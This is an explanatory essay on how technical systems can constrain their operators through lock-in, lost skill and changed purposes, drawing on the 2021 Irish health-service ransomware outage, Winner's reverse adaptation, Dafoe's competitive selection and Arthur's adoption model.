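# Can automated systems come to control the people who run them? Lock-in, dependence and changed purposes

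## What it means for a system to constrain its operators

People build technical systems to serve purposes they have chosen. Writers in philosophy, economics and organisation studies have argued that a system can later become so hard to change, and its operators so unused to working without it, that its requirements start to determine what those operators can do. Inertia here means whatever makes a working system hard to stop, change or redirect. One health service had to switch off all its computers overnight, and the aftermath helps clarify what the argument can mean.

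### Ireland's health service without computers

On 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware in the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Ransomware encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The HSE chose to switch off all its IT systems and cut its national network off from the internet. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned, primary care staff could then no longer see appointment lists, contact details, patient histories or treatment plans.

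Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, held focus groups with 36 health workers four to five months later. Radiotherapy had stopped, and one participant recalled that staff could not even identify the patients to tell them not to come. The service put up public notices asking people to phone before their appointments. Many staff had always worked on computers, so more experienced colleagues had to train them to record on paper. Clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose radiotherapy from memory. But where a service still kept paper records, a participant called the effect "negligible".

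Recovery took more than four months. By 21 September the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The attackers had released a decryption key six days after the attack, and PwC thought it highly likely that recovery would have taken much longer without it.

HSE managers estimated that the attack had encrypted 80% of their environment, so this was not a free choice between a working system and none. But it took the machines away and left everything else in place, which almost never happens on purpose.

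### Four claims that people run together

Summing up the episode as "the computers had come to run the hospitals" combines at least four claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. All four concern a sociotechnical system, meaning machines together with the people, organisations, rules and skills that make them work. The HSE's system included over 1,000 applications and 70,000 devices, as well as some 350 IT staff and the working habits of about 130,000 employees.

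**The system becomes hard to change.** Economists call the strong form of this lock-in, where no one gains by abandoning a technology on their own, even if everyone would gain by abandoning it together. The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes people who are content to go on as they are, though they would be happier doing something else if everybody else did it too. For example, a hospital may keep an inferior record format because switching alone could stop it from exchanging records with neighbouring hospitals, which keep the format for the same reason. The switching cost is what a user or organisation must spend or lose to move to an alternative, such as by retraining staff, converting old records and delaying treatment. It does not include money already spent. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational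 Path Dependence*, observe that if past investment were enough to bind an organisation, every investment would bind it and the idea would explain nothing.

Lock-in is often discussed alongside path dependence, but the two are different. In a path-dependent process, the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and preferences. David formally defines a random process as path dependent when its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. In other random processes, the long-run odds are the same wherever the process began. A process can be path dependent whether or not its result is bad. For example, a country may drive on the right because of a historical accident, and its drivers are no worse off for it.

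Sydow and colleagues split the process into three stages. At first the choice is fairly open. Then a decision sets off a self-reinforcing pattern, in which each person who follows a routine makes it more worthwhile for the next person to follow it, and reversal grows steadily harder. In the last stage the organisation repeats the pattern even when better options exist. Sydow and colleagues add that in an organisation, unlike in a market, a manager can order people to stop. Such orders sometimes fail, but because managers can give them, lock-in inside an organisation is a matter of degree.

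**Operators lose the ability to work without the system.** People depend on a system when they can't do a task acceptably without it. The obvious cause is deskilling, the loss of a human ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task, but hospital outages point to other causes that may matter as much. After a cyberattack in May 2024 on Ascension, an American hospital chain, National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* described veteran nurses who remembered paper charts and many newer ones who had never used them. The organisation had lost the skill through staff turnover, without any individual nurse forgetting it. This is a union's account, and The Baltimore Banner notes that nurses at one affected hospital were in contract negotiations at the time. But a systematic review of hospital cyberattacks, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*,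 describes the same pattern. It cites research on junior doctors who had learned entirely on digital systems and struggled with paper, and it predicts that the weakness will deepen.

Operators can depend on a system even when they have the skills to work without it. An intensive care nurse in Wichita with years of experience using paper charts told WUWF (2024) that she had nearly given a critically ill patient the wrong medication because she could not scan it as usual. She lacked a check that existed only in the machine, much as the Irish clinics lacked a list of patients that existed only there.

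**The system's technical needs determine how people work.** This can happen even when everyone could easily replace the system and the operators have kept all their skills. Some of the Irish evidence comes from what changed when the computers stopped working. Staff met in person, often daily, and made decisions locally; one participant said that the hierarchy had gone. In residential homes, workers found they had time to sit and talk to residents. The computers may have been taking up that time. The evidence that they had also been maintaining the hierarchy is weaker, because any emergency can make an organisation less hierarchical, and the community focus groups had only eleven members in total.

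**People revise the system's purpose to fit what it can do.** The political theorist Langdon Winner called this adjustment of human ends to the available means "reverse adaptation". Suppose a clinic buys scheduling software that counts filled appointments, and after some years its managers treat filling appointments as the clinic's purpose. The Irish outage is not an example, because staff kept their original purpose when they lost the means to pursue it. They postponed low-risk appointments and sent cancer patients to private hospitals for urgent treatment.

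### The right to stop a system and the ability to stop it

The HSE clearly had formal authority, the recognised right to stop or change a system. It is less clear whether it had effective control, the practical ability to stop or change a system without consequences that one is unable or unwilling to accept. A body can keep the right for decades while gradually losing the ability.

Economists have worked out a version of this that concerns people in organisations and not machines. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from what they call real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks her own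 favourite, worth *B* to her. If she does not know them, she does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate's favourite is worth only a fraction α of *B* to her on average. Her expected payoff is therefore

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find out. The middle term is the interesting one. With *E* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.9 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the superior makes the choice herself in 20% of cases and approves the subordinate's in 72%. She may overrule him every time, and mostly has no good reason to. Overload and urgency push *E* down further, and so the control moves without any change in the rules.

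Something like this happened to the HSE's board before the attack. Its risk register gave a major cyber incident a 75% likelihood, but PwC found that no one had fully conveyed to the board how exposed the organisation was, and that the organisation had made little progress on known weaknesses over several years. The board had the authority to order repairs but didn't know enough to press for them.

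On the night of the attack, the HSE knew what it wanted to do and did it within hours, but it had no tolerable way to cope with the consequences. Aghion and Tirole's model covers a lack of information but not this problem, which is why the definition of effective control above includes how hard the consequences of acting are to bear. Two organisations with identical software and legal powers can therefore differ in effective control if only one has kept paper forms and people who know how to fill them in.

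It also matters whose control is in question. Owners hold the formal authority, operators run the system day to day, users rely on what it delivers, and the public pays for it or lives with its effects without using it. A system can serve one of these groups by constraining another. In *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals that had given up paper records, a senior physician guessed that he used to find the record he needed at night 80–90% of the time, and that the electronic system had brought this close to 100%. Patients benefit when the system works, but the doctors on duty bear the risk that it will fail during the night, which most of those in the study found frightening. Sydow and colleagues similarly argue that whether a fixed routine is inefficient depends on whether one considers a department, the whole organisation or the wider field.

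### What would count for and against each claim

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | The cost of leaving rises the longer the system runs | The cost stays level, or one party leaves alone without loss |
| Dependence | People do the task worse unaided than they or their predecessors once did, and below an acceptable standard | Unaided work remains acceptable |
| Technical needs dictate work | Routines follow the machine's requirements and change when the machine does | Workplaces with the same machine organise the work differently |
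| Reverse adaptation | The purpose changes without anyone having argued for the change | Someone argued openly for the new purpose, or the old one survives |

An easy and successful withdrawal would count against both lock-in and dependence. It would not refute the other two claims, because a system can set the routines of work or change a purpose while it runs and still be easy to remove. A difficult withdrawal is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may reflect poor preparation. The HSE lost its systems overnight, with backups that held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data and emergency plans that assumed the infrastructure would keep running. Nurses at the Baltimore hospital said they had trained for outages of hours, then worked for four weeks with a spreadsheet and a fax machine. A planned exit with a year of training would surely have been less disruptive. These outages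 reflect both how unprepared people were and how dependent they were, and nobody has a clean way to separate the two after the fact. The outages also don't show that leaving gets harder over time, since that would take at least two measurements.

The test for dependence needs a baseline for a similar reason. If people work worse without a tool than with it, that may only mean it is a good tool. The Norwegian doctors would have found fewer records on paper, but this was also true before the computers came.

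Economists have argued longest over lock-in. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea, argue that if a better arrangement would leave everyone better off after all the costs of moving, some entrepreneur will organise the move, so serious lock-in must be very rare. David answers that this defines lock-in as something that could hardly last, since sensible people would leave if everyone would profit after every cost was counted. He looks instead at the costs of leaving, because some of them were avoidable at the start. For example, the money that organisations spent repairing old software before the year 2000 looked like productive investment but was partly a delayed cost of earlier choices. He also denies that a system's eventual fall proves it was never locked in. Microwave transmission helped to undo the old regulation of American telephones, but it came from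 outside the regulated system. David seems right on both points, though calling a cost avoidable requires saying what would have happened otherwise.

The test for reverse adaptation is whether anyone argued for the change. PwC accepted that the parts of the health service that relied on paper were arguably the best equipped to withstand the attack, but it still recommended more digital services, with stronger protection. This was a choice, wise or not, because PwC stated the recommendation and gave its reasons, and the HSE could refuse it. It would be unfair to call it reverse adaptation just because it led to more digital systems.

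None of the four claims requires the machine to have a will. Sydow and colleagues define a path-dependent pattern as the product of unintended consequences and positive feedback, and they warn against treating it as an object with a force of its own. The pressure comes from people, each responding sensibly to what others have already done. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be a separate problem, and evidence about hospital software would not show that such a system exists.

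Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, urge researchers to move from historical case studies to simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation. They have a point, since history can show that a system persisted but not what else might have lasted. But the alternatives have limits too. A simulation can establish that a mechanism would produce lock-in under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions held anywhere. Experiments can measure lost skill against a proper comparison group, but usually on small tasks and over short periods, whereas an organisation may lose its skills over a generation of staff. Workplace studies record routines that simulations and experiments miss, but often at a single site. Researchers have to study large breakdowns as they happen, because a controlled trial would mean causing one deliberately,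 for example by cutting off emergency departments' records. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found a substantial rise in workload and a variable effect on crowding, but could not establish that the breakdown caused either.

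## The argument that means can reshape the ends they serve

When Langdon Winner introduced the term reverse adaptation in 1977, writers had been arguing for more than a century about whether people end up serving their own machines. They disagreed about what pushes people to do this, and each answer implies a different remedy.

### From Butler to Ellul

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the novelist Samuel Butler treated machines as a new race of beings evolving alongside people. He thought the two races depended on each other, because machines could not reproduce without people, and people drew countless benefits from machines while spending more and more of their lives tending them. He wrote that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2022).

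Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler gave the argument to a fictional scholar who persuades his country to destroy most of its machines. The scholar makes two points. The first is that machines might become conscious, since a mollusc has little consciousness either and machines have developed far faster than animals did. The second is that people rely on machines so heavily that they would suffer terribly if they stopped looking after them, so the servant has gradually become the master. Only the second point concerns inertia, and it does not require machines to be conscious. Citing Butler as a believer in either point would be a mistake, because he told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition.

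In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx contrasted the craftsman, who uses a tool, with the factory worker, who serves a machine and has to keep up with its movements. But he blamed the owners. He argued that machinery could have shortened the working day, but owners lengthened it to keep expensive equipment running. If Marx was right, different owners could use the same machines for a different purpose. Winner later checked this against the history of the Soviet Union.

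In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar reversal that didn't involve machines. He argued that an office is reliable only if its staff follow rules strictly, so it trains and rewards them to do so. Eventually officials follow a rule for its own sake, even where this defeats its purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew over the South Pole with an American expedition. American officials refused him citizenship because the law required five years' continuous residence, and he had spent part of that time in Antarctica. Merton later made the same point about technology, and Mars Hill Audio quotes his remark that "'Know-how' takes on an ultimate value".

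Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, extended the idea to the whole of modern society. His word "technique" covers any method that people choose for its efficiency, including planning, advertising and opinion polling as well as machinery. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) reports his argument that people still talk about happiness, liberty and justice but treat them as settled, and put their effort into comparing methods. The most efficient method is then selected automatically, so the human being no longer chooses and becomes, in Ellul's phrase, "a device for recording effects and results".

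This goes too far, because a method is efficient only at producing some particular thing from some particular resource. A farm that gets the most wheat from each worker may get less from each hectare than its neighbour, and someone has to decide which measure matters. Ellul partly concedes this when he says that people drop an excellent method because it turns out to be less efficient "from another point of view". His better observation is that people often make this decision without noticing, for example by adopting whichever measure is easiest to collect.

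### Winner's argument step by step

Winner starts from the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person has an end in mind, compares a few instruments, picks a suitable one, uses it properly, and judges the result by the original end. He thinks this happens but is the exception in large modern systems, where hardly anyone takes part in the whole sequence. Customers arrive only at the last stage, when they accept a product whose purpose and design other people decided. Employees work somewhere in the middle, on a component.

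One of Winner's examples of reverse adaptation is the American college entrance test of the 1970s. Computers scored it, so it consisted of multiple-choice questions, and an official of the testing organisation said that teachers would not require writing from their students if the test did not. The test was supposed to measure education, and schools began to teach what it could measure. (The College Board did add an essay to its main test in 2005, and dropped it again in 2021. So people could change the instrument, though they had trouble making the change last.)

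The more ambitious argument, about large systems, begins with interdependence. A large system connects parts that used to operate separately, so each part now needs what the others supply. Suppose an electricity company is building a power station that will take eight years to finish and forty to pay for. It needs coal, railways, trained staff, permits and customers, and trouble with any of them could ruin the investment. Its managers can't leave these to luck, so they plan, which for Winner means forecasting what the system will need and then getting control of it. They may buy the coal mine or sign a twenty-year contract with the railway. The system then expands to include things that used to lie outside it.

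The system's purposes also come from outside. Customers may decide to use less electricity, or a legislature may decide that clean air matters more than cheap power. In Winner's account of the ordinary view of tool use, the people who set the ends are supposed to be free to change them. But to the managers of a half-built power station, a change of purpose is a disturbance much like a coal strike, and they have the same reason to prevent it. Winner imagines them asking why they should not treat ends as an "input" like any other.

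The last step is the weakest. A company with a reason to control demand may be unable to do so, and it has other ways to protect itself against surprises. It could build several small stations instead of one large one, or keep some capacity in reserve, without trying to change what its customers want. Whether managers try to shape demand or adapt to it will depend on which costs less. Winner's reasoning therefore applies best where equipment is large, slow to build and useless for anything else. He allows for exceptions, saying that his patterns are not universal and that people sometimes do relate means to ends in the traditional way.

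### Five patterns

Winner describes five ways reverse adaptation can happen in large systems. He gives examples of each from America in the 1960s and 1970s, and later examples are easy to find.

The system may control its own markets. Here Winner follows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who listed three methods: buying up suppliers or sales outlets, growing big enough to dictate prices, and signing long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel. In August 2024, the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default on their products. Google spent over $26 billion on such payments in 2021. The case fits Winner's pattern imperfectly, because Mehta also thought Google had the best search engine,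 and many users would presumably have chosen it anyway.

A system may also influence the politicians and agencies that are supposed to regulate it. Winner points to railways, oil companies, public utilities and food producers, and says that the US Food and Drug Administration regularly let companies put untested additives in mass-produced food. The Boeing 737 MAX is a later case. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and in 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the agency had delegated too much. The agency could still refuse approval but often knew too little to do so, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

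When a system has achieved its purpose, the people in it may look for a new one. By the mid-1970s NASA had landed astronauts on the Moon, and Winner lists what it proposed next: a space shuttle, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and even colonies on asteroids. He thought the underlying argument was always that the aerospace "team" must stay together. Something similar happened when the shuttle neared retirement. In 2010 Congress ordered NASA to build a large new rocket and, where practicable, to use the shuttle's contracts, workforce and hardware. The main destination has since changed from an asteroid to the Moon, but the rocket program has continued.

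The fourth pattern is that a system promotes the needs it serves. Winner has advertising in mind. He argues that someone who says he must have an automatic garage-door opener really does want one, so it makes no sense to call the need false. But the need isn't autonomous either, because it exists partly because a manufacturer needed people to have it. Winner accepts that people's wants have always depended on what was available, but replies that deliberate manipulation had never been so extensive. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, described the practice to Axios in 2017. He said the company's founders had asked themselves how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible, and he called likes and comments "a social-validation feedback loop". Parker had seen these choices from the inside, though he had left long before the interview and had become a critic.

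Finally, a system may find or create a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage, that justifies its growth. Winner says that the US Department of Defense could always produce intelligence of a "gap" in whichever area it wanted new equipment. Such organisations choose which of their own figures to publicise, and outsiders seldom have the information to ask what has been left out. Winner doesn't accuse them of lying. In his most ironic example, power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

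The MX missile, which the United States developed in the 1970s and 1980s, is a later case of a weapon that outlasted the main argument for it. Its supporters' main argument was that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's existing land-based missiles in their silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft played down this danger, since American submarines and bombers could still retaliate, yet it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in those same silos. The commission had other reasons for deploying the missile, including a stronger position in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

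### Who is at the wheel

Winner's book uses phrases like "the system seeks" and "the system decides" throughout, but he explicitly denies that machines have intentions. His "system" includes the people in it, and its behaviour is what they and their equipment do together. He says nobody has claimed that technology has separated from human motives altogether. Even in Ellul's account, people desire, think and decide at every stage. Winner compares the situation to a car and says he does not mean that "there is no one at the wheel", but that the relationship between driver and car is often not what the ordinary picture of tool use would lead us to expect.

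Critics can fairly say that this way of talking still hides too much. NASA's proposals came from managers who wanted to keep their jobs and contractors who wanted orders, and went to members of Congress with factories in their districts. Saying "the system sought a new mission" leaves out the people who gained and makes it hard to hold them responsible. Winner knew a Marxist version of this complaint, which holds that supposed technical necessities are public policies a ruling class has adjusted to suit itself.

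Winner replies that it would make little difference who these people were, because anyone in control, whatever their class or interests, would have to take approximately the same steps to keep the technology running and growing. In principle, one could test this by replacing the people and seeing whether the behaviour persists. He uses the Russian Revolution as his test.

In *State and Revolution* (1917), Lenin expected ordinary workers to take turns running the administration. He thought engineers would serve the armed workers even better than they had served the capitalists, and that technical progress would eventually abolish the division between mental and physical labour. The following year he urged the new government to study and adopt the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and cutting out unnecessary ones. He called it a mixture of "refined brutality"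 and great scientific achievement. Sixty years later, the owners had gone but the factories worked in much the same way. Winner judged that the Soviet Union had become steadily better at production and defence but had failed miserably to abolish classes and give workers control.

This is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test. The revolution was followed by civil war and economic collapse, and Winner says it would be absurd to attribute the outcome to technology alone. Lenin also admired the Taylor system, so the machinery did not force him to adopt it against his will. Most importantly, the new managers held the same kind of posts as the old ones and had similar reasons to want obedient workers. Replacing people can show that individual character matters little, but not whether the equipment or the incentives of the job shaped their behaviour. Separating those two effects would require keeping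 the equipment and changing the incentives, for example by rewarding the managers of a space programme for closing it on time.

Winner's other examples give him some support. He considers the Army Corps of Engineers one of the best illustrations of a body that regulates itself. The Corps and NASA, another of his examples, are public agencies, so the behaviour doesn't require a profit motive. But two projects he mentions alongside NASA's count against him. The American supersonic airliner and a system for shooting down ballistic missiles both had powerful contractors behind them, yet Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971 and voted in 1975 to shut down the country's only missile defence site.

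### Telling reverse adaptation from a change of mind

Winner suggests that if a system is important to society, and a new purpose is crucial to the system's survival, the purpose will get support whatever its real value. This hypothesis predicts outcomes only if we can judge what is crucial before we know how the vote went. A defender could say that the airliner fits the hypothesis because Boeing survived without it, so it can't have been crucial. But that judgment is made after the vote, and the same reasoning could explain any outcome.

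The definition of reverse adaptation has a similar problem. People adjust their ends to their means all the time, and often they are right to. Someone who buys a bicycle to get to work may discover that she enjoys cycling and start riding on weekends. The philosopher John Dewey argued in the 1930s that intelligent choice works this way, because we can't know what an end is worth until we know what it takes to achieve it, and we learn that by trying. If every change of purpose that follows a new technology counts as reverse adaptation, the term covers learning as well as capture, and reverse adaptation is not alarming in itself.

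In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes three ways that preferences can change. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Another person might deliberately train himself to want what he can have, and a third might try both options and learn which he prefers. A preference based on learning tends to last when the other option becomes available again, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes as soon as he could reach them. So one way to test a changed purpose is to bring back the alternative and see what people choose. If a town has come to regard driving as the natural way to travel, a good bus service would show whether its residents really prefer cars or had just stopped thinking about anything else.

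When the alternative can't be brought back, we have to rely on weaker signs of reverse adaptation. One is that a new purpose appeared just as the old one ran out. Another is that no one who lacked the system would now build it for the new purpose. The MX missile shows signs of reverse adaptation, because its supporters kept the weapon after giving up on the problem it was meant to solve. NASA's rocket is a less clear case, because Congress deliberately chose to preserve the shuttle's workforce and industry and said so openly, though this may have been a poor reason to build it.

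Open argument is therefore good evidence of a real choice, though Winner's remarks on crises suggest an exception. When a power company is the only source of figures on a power shortage, legislators can debate the shortage for weeks and still consider only what the company chose to tell them. Independent information matters about as much as debate in judging whether they had a real choice.

Winner also suggested that someone could measure how common these patterns are by working out what share of the US federal budget, or of consumer spending, fits his account rather than the ordinary picture of tool use. He said this wasn't his purpose, and his book doesn't attempt it. His examples, and the later ones given here, can show that the patterns occur but not how often.

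### Contested designs and competitive selection

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, the sociologists who founded the approach called the social construction of technology, would object to an earlier part of the argument. In a 1984 paper they studied the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model of the 1870s, which now looks like a clumsy first attempt, because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. Air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders using them began to win races. Pinch and Bijker concluded that groups of people understand the same object differently, and that a design becomes standard when enough of them consider their problem solved, not because the machine's own logic requires it.

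Users can also keep changing a technology's purpose after its design has settled. The sociologist Claude Fischer showed in the 1980s that American telephone companies had for decades promoted the telephone as a practical device for business and household errands and treated chatting as a trivial use. Customers chatted anyway, and the companies began to advertise sociable calls in the 1920s, well after the habit had formed. This is almost the opposite of Winner's fourth pattern, since the customers discovered the need and the system's managers adapted to it.

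These studies refute the strong claim that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. They do less damage to Winner's argument, because he is interested in what happens after people commit themselves to a system and never says they had only one way to build it. The telephone companies also had little reason to resist sociable calls, which made them money and required no new network. A demand that made the network worthless would have been a harder test of his argument.

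In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that the two sides can each be right at a different scale. Someone who studies a single invention over a few years will see people disagreeing and making choices. Over centuries and across many societies, those choices may matter much less, because competition removes some of them. Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that gain wealth and military power tend to expand, and the others have to imitate them or risk being conquered or impoverished. A farming society may have good reasons to reject factories and artillery, and may do so until a neighbour that has both invades. Competition can therefore fill the world with factories and artillery even if nobody wanted that outcome and the machines have no will of their own.

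The mechanism works only under certain conditions. The competition must be severe enough that losing does serious harm, and the technology must give an advantage in it, as artillery does. Societies must be able to copy one another, or the less successful ones must disappear, and either process can take generations. Competitors must also be unable to agree to do without the technology, or unable to trust one another to keep the agreement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme. Societies have more freedom where competitive pressure is weak. Japan's rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century, when they faced few foreign threats, although historians disagree about how far guns disappeared. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

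There is some statistical evidence that competition has this effect. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over the past two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which they treat as a sign of stronger competition. Their explanation is that leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to choose policies that speed up adoption. This supports Dafoe's first condition, but it concerns the speed of adoption, and a country could adopt railways quickly without giving up anything it valued. There has also been only one international system to observe, so it is hard to rule out the effects of other changes over the same two centuries.

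Winner's and Dafoe's arguments both describe pressure without a mechanical will behind it, but they apply in nearly opposite circumstances, so Dafoe's can't be used to defend Winner's. Winner's managers can look for new missions and cultivate new needs because they control their surroundings, and a company that controls its market has little to fear from competitors. Dafoe's societies have to adapt because they control so little. Reverse adaptation should therefore be most common in organisations protected from competition, and selection should be strongest among those exposed to it. Both can happen at once on different scales. An arms manufacturer may have a single loyal customer and be free to invent reasons for its next missile, while that customer is a state with real enemies and can't afford to spend too much on the wrong weapons.

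## Formal models of lock-in, races and lost skill

Winner and Dafoe both argue that people who each act sensibly can produce a result that none of them chose. Such arguments are hard to check in words because they depend heavily on how strong the pressures are. In a formal model, the author has to write down what each person gains and loses, so a reader can change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds. Economists have modelled lock-in and competitive races this way for decades, and in 2026 three engineers in South Korea tried to do the same for lost skill.

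### Adoption that feeds on itself

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who worked it out in a 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In it, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People whose old equipment has worn out arrive one at a time in random order, choose A or B, and keep it. Half are type R and prefer A, and half are type S and prefer B. Each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

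Suppose type R values A at 10 and B at 8, type S values them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If *n*<sub>A</sub> people have chosen A and *n*<sub>B</sub> have chosen B, the next S-type gets 8 + 0.1*n*<sub>A</sub> from A and 10 + 0.1*n*<sub>B</sub> from B. She chooses A, against her own taste, when

*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20.

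From then on, both types choose A, which lengthens A's lead, so B never gets another customer. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

The lead goes up by one with each R-type and down by one with each S-type, like a running count of heads minus tails, until it passes 20 in one direction. This is certain to happen eventually, and with these numbers it takes between 400 and 450 arrivals on average. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one, because that depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

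However, accidents of timing decide the outcome only when the two technologies are almost equally popular. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online walkthrough of the mathematics, gives a formula for unequal numbers of the two types. If 51% of arrivals prefer A, then A wins about 70% of the time, and if 55% prefer it, A wins over 98% of the time.

In this example, neither technology is better overall. Arthur uses another example to show that the worse technology can win. Everyone has the same tastes, but one technology improves faster than the other as people adopt it. Suppose A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its earlier adopters, and B is worth 8 plus 0.2 for each of its own. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next person. B would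 have been worth 28 if everyone had chosen it instead, but nobody had a reason to choose it first.

The model also shows why small taxes or subsidies stop working. When A is 21 adopters ahead, any tax or subsidy above 0.1 will bring the next S-type back to B. When A is 500 ahead and B has no users, it must exceed 48. The tax or subsidy needed to change course rises with the number of people who have already adopted. If a system is becoming locked in, the evidence should show the same rise.

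Nobody in Arthur's model switches, because each person's benefit is fixed on the day of adoption. To model people who are already using a system, we have to assume that its value depends on how many others use it now. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a gauge is more useful to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same one. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (2008) adds direct effects of this kind to Arthur's model.

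With that assumption, suppose that 500 people use A and nobody uses B, and that B then improves by 5. An S-type user now gets 8 + 50 = 58 from A. If she moves to B alone, she gets about 15. If everyone moves together, she gets 15 + 50 = 65, and an R-type user goes from 60 to 63. Both types would gain from a joint move, but neither will move first. An S-type user would choose to switch only after about 215 others had, and an R-type user only after about 235.

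With the same numbers, the trap can be easy to remove. If half the users are of each type, a joint move is worth 2,500 in total, so an entrepreneur who could get all 500 users to agree to switch on the same day would have a good business, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. The trap also disappears if the cost of conversion is high enough. If retraining and copying old records cost each user 4, the R-types would lose by moving, so a switch to B would no longer make everyone better off. David's reply still applies, because that cost may itself be a result of having chosen A.

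Arthur's result holds only if the benefits of adoption keep growing. If learning runs out, both technologies can survive. If popularity makes a technology more expensive, they share the market. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets costlier as builders use up the good dam sites. The effect also has to be strong enough to matter in a market of realistic size. If each adopter adds only 0.01, the critical lead is 200, and reaching it takes about 40,000 arrivals on average. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns either technology, whereas an owner of B could give it away until it caught up. He thought that expectations could make lock-in worse, since people may choose whatever they think will win. His mathematics doesn't depend on his best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which historians and economists dispute.

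A customer who can't easily leave a vendor may also monitor its product less closely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that has bought an AI system and must decide how closely to monitor it for harm. Evidence of harm is useful to the company only if it can then leave or get compensation. They assume that a switching cost of *s* reduces the recoverable share of the company's losses from δ to δ/(1 + *s*). In their worked example, raising *s* from 1 to 9 reduces monitoring effort from 0.10 to 0.03. The vendor is then less likely to be caught, so it spends less on prevention, and the probability of harm rises from 0.27 to 0.37.

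This adds to Aghion and Tirole's account of authority, in which a superior loses control because finding out the facts is hard. Here the customer stops looking because the facts would be of little use to it. Much of the result follows from the assumption about recoverable losses, and Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative. They also say that lock-in makes the problem worse but isn't required for it.

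### Competitors who can't stop alone

In Arthur's model, people get stuck because they benefit from doing what others do, but rivals can also get stuck because each is trying to take something from the other.

In a simple example, two insurers use software to decide claims, and staff check every decision before it goes out. Each insurer earns 10 a year before the costs of checking and mistakes. Checking costs 2 and prevents mistakes that would cost 4. But an insurer that stops checking can settle claims in minutes, and if its rival still takes days, it takes business worth 5 from that rival. The profits are as follows, with the first insurer's listed first.

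| | Second insurer keeps review | Second insurer drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer keeps review | 8, 8 | 3, 11 |
| First insurer drops review | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

The first insurer earns more by dropping review whatever the second does. It earns 11 instead of 8 if the second keeps review, and 6 instead of 3 if the second drops it. The second is in the same position, so both drop review and earn 6 each, although they would earn 8 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each insurer still has the formal authority to rehire its reviewers, but doing so alone would cut its profit from 6 to 3.

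The result depends on whether dropping review attracts business worth more than 2, because an insurer that drops it saves 2 on checking but loses 4 to mistakes. If customers cared less about speed, or if courts made insurers pay more for their mistakes, both insurers would keep their reviewers. If mistakes cost the insurers less than checking does, both are better off without review, and only the customers whose claims the software gets wrong are worse off.

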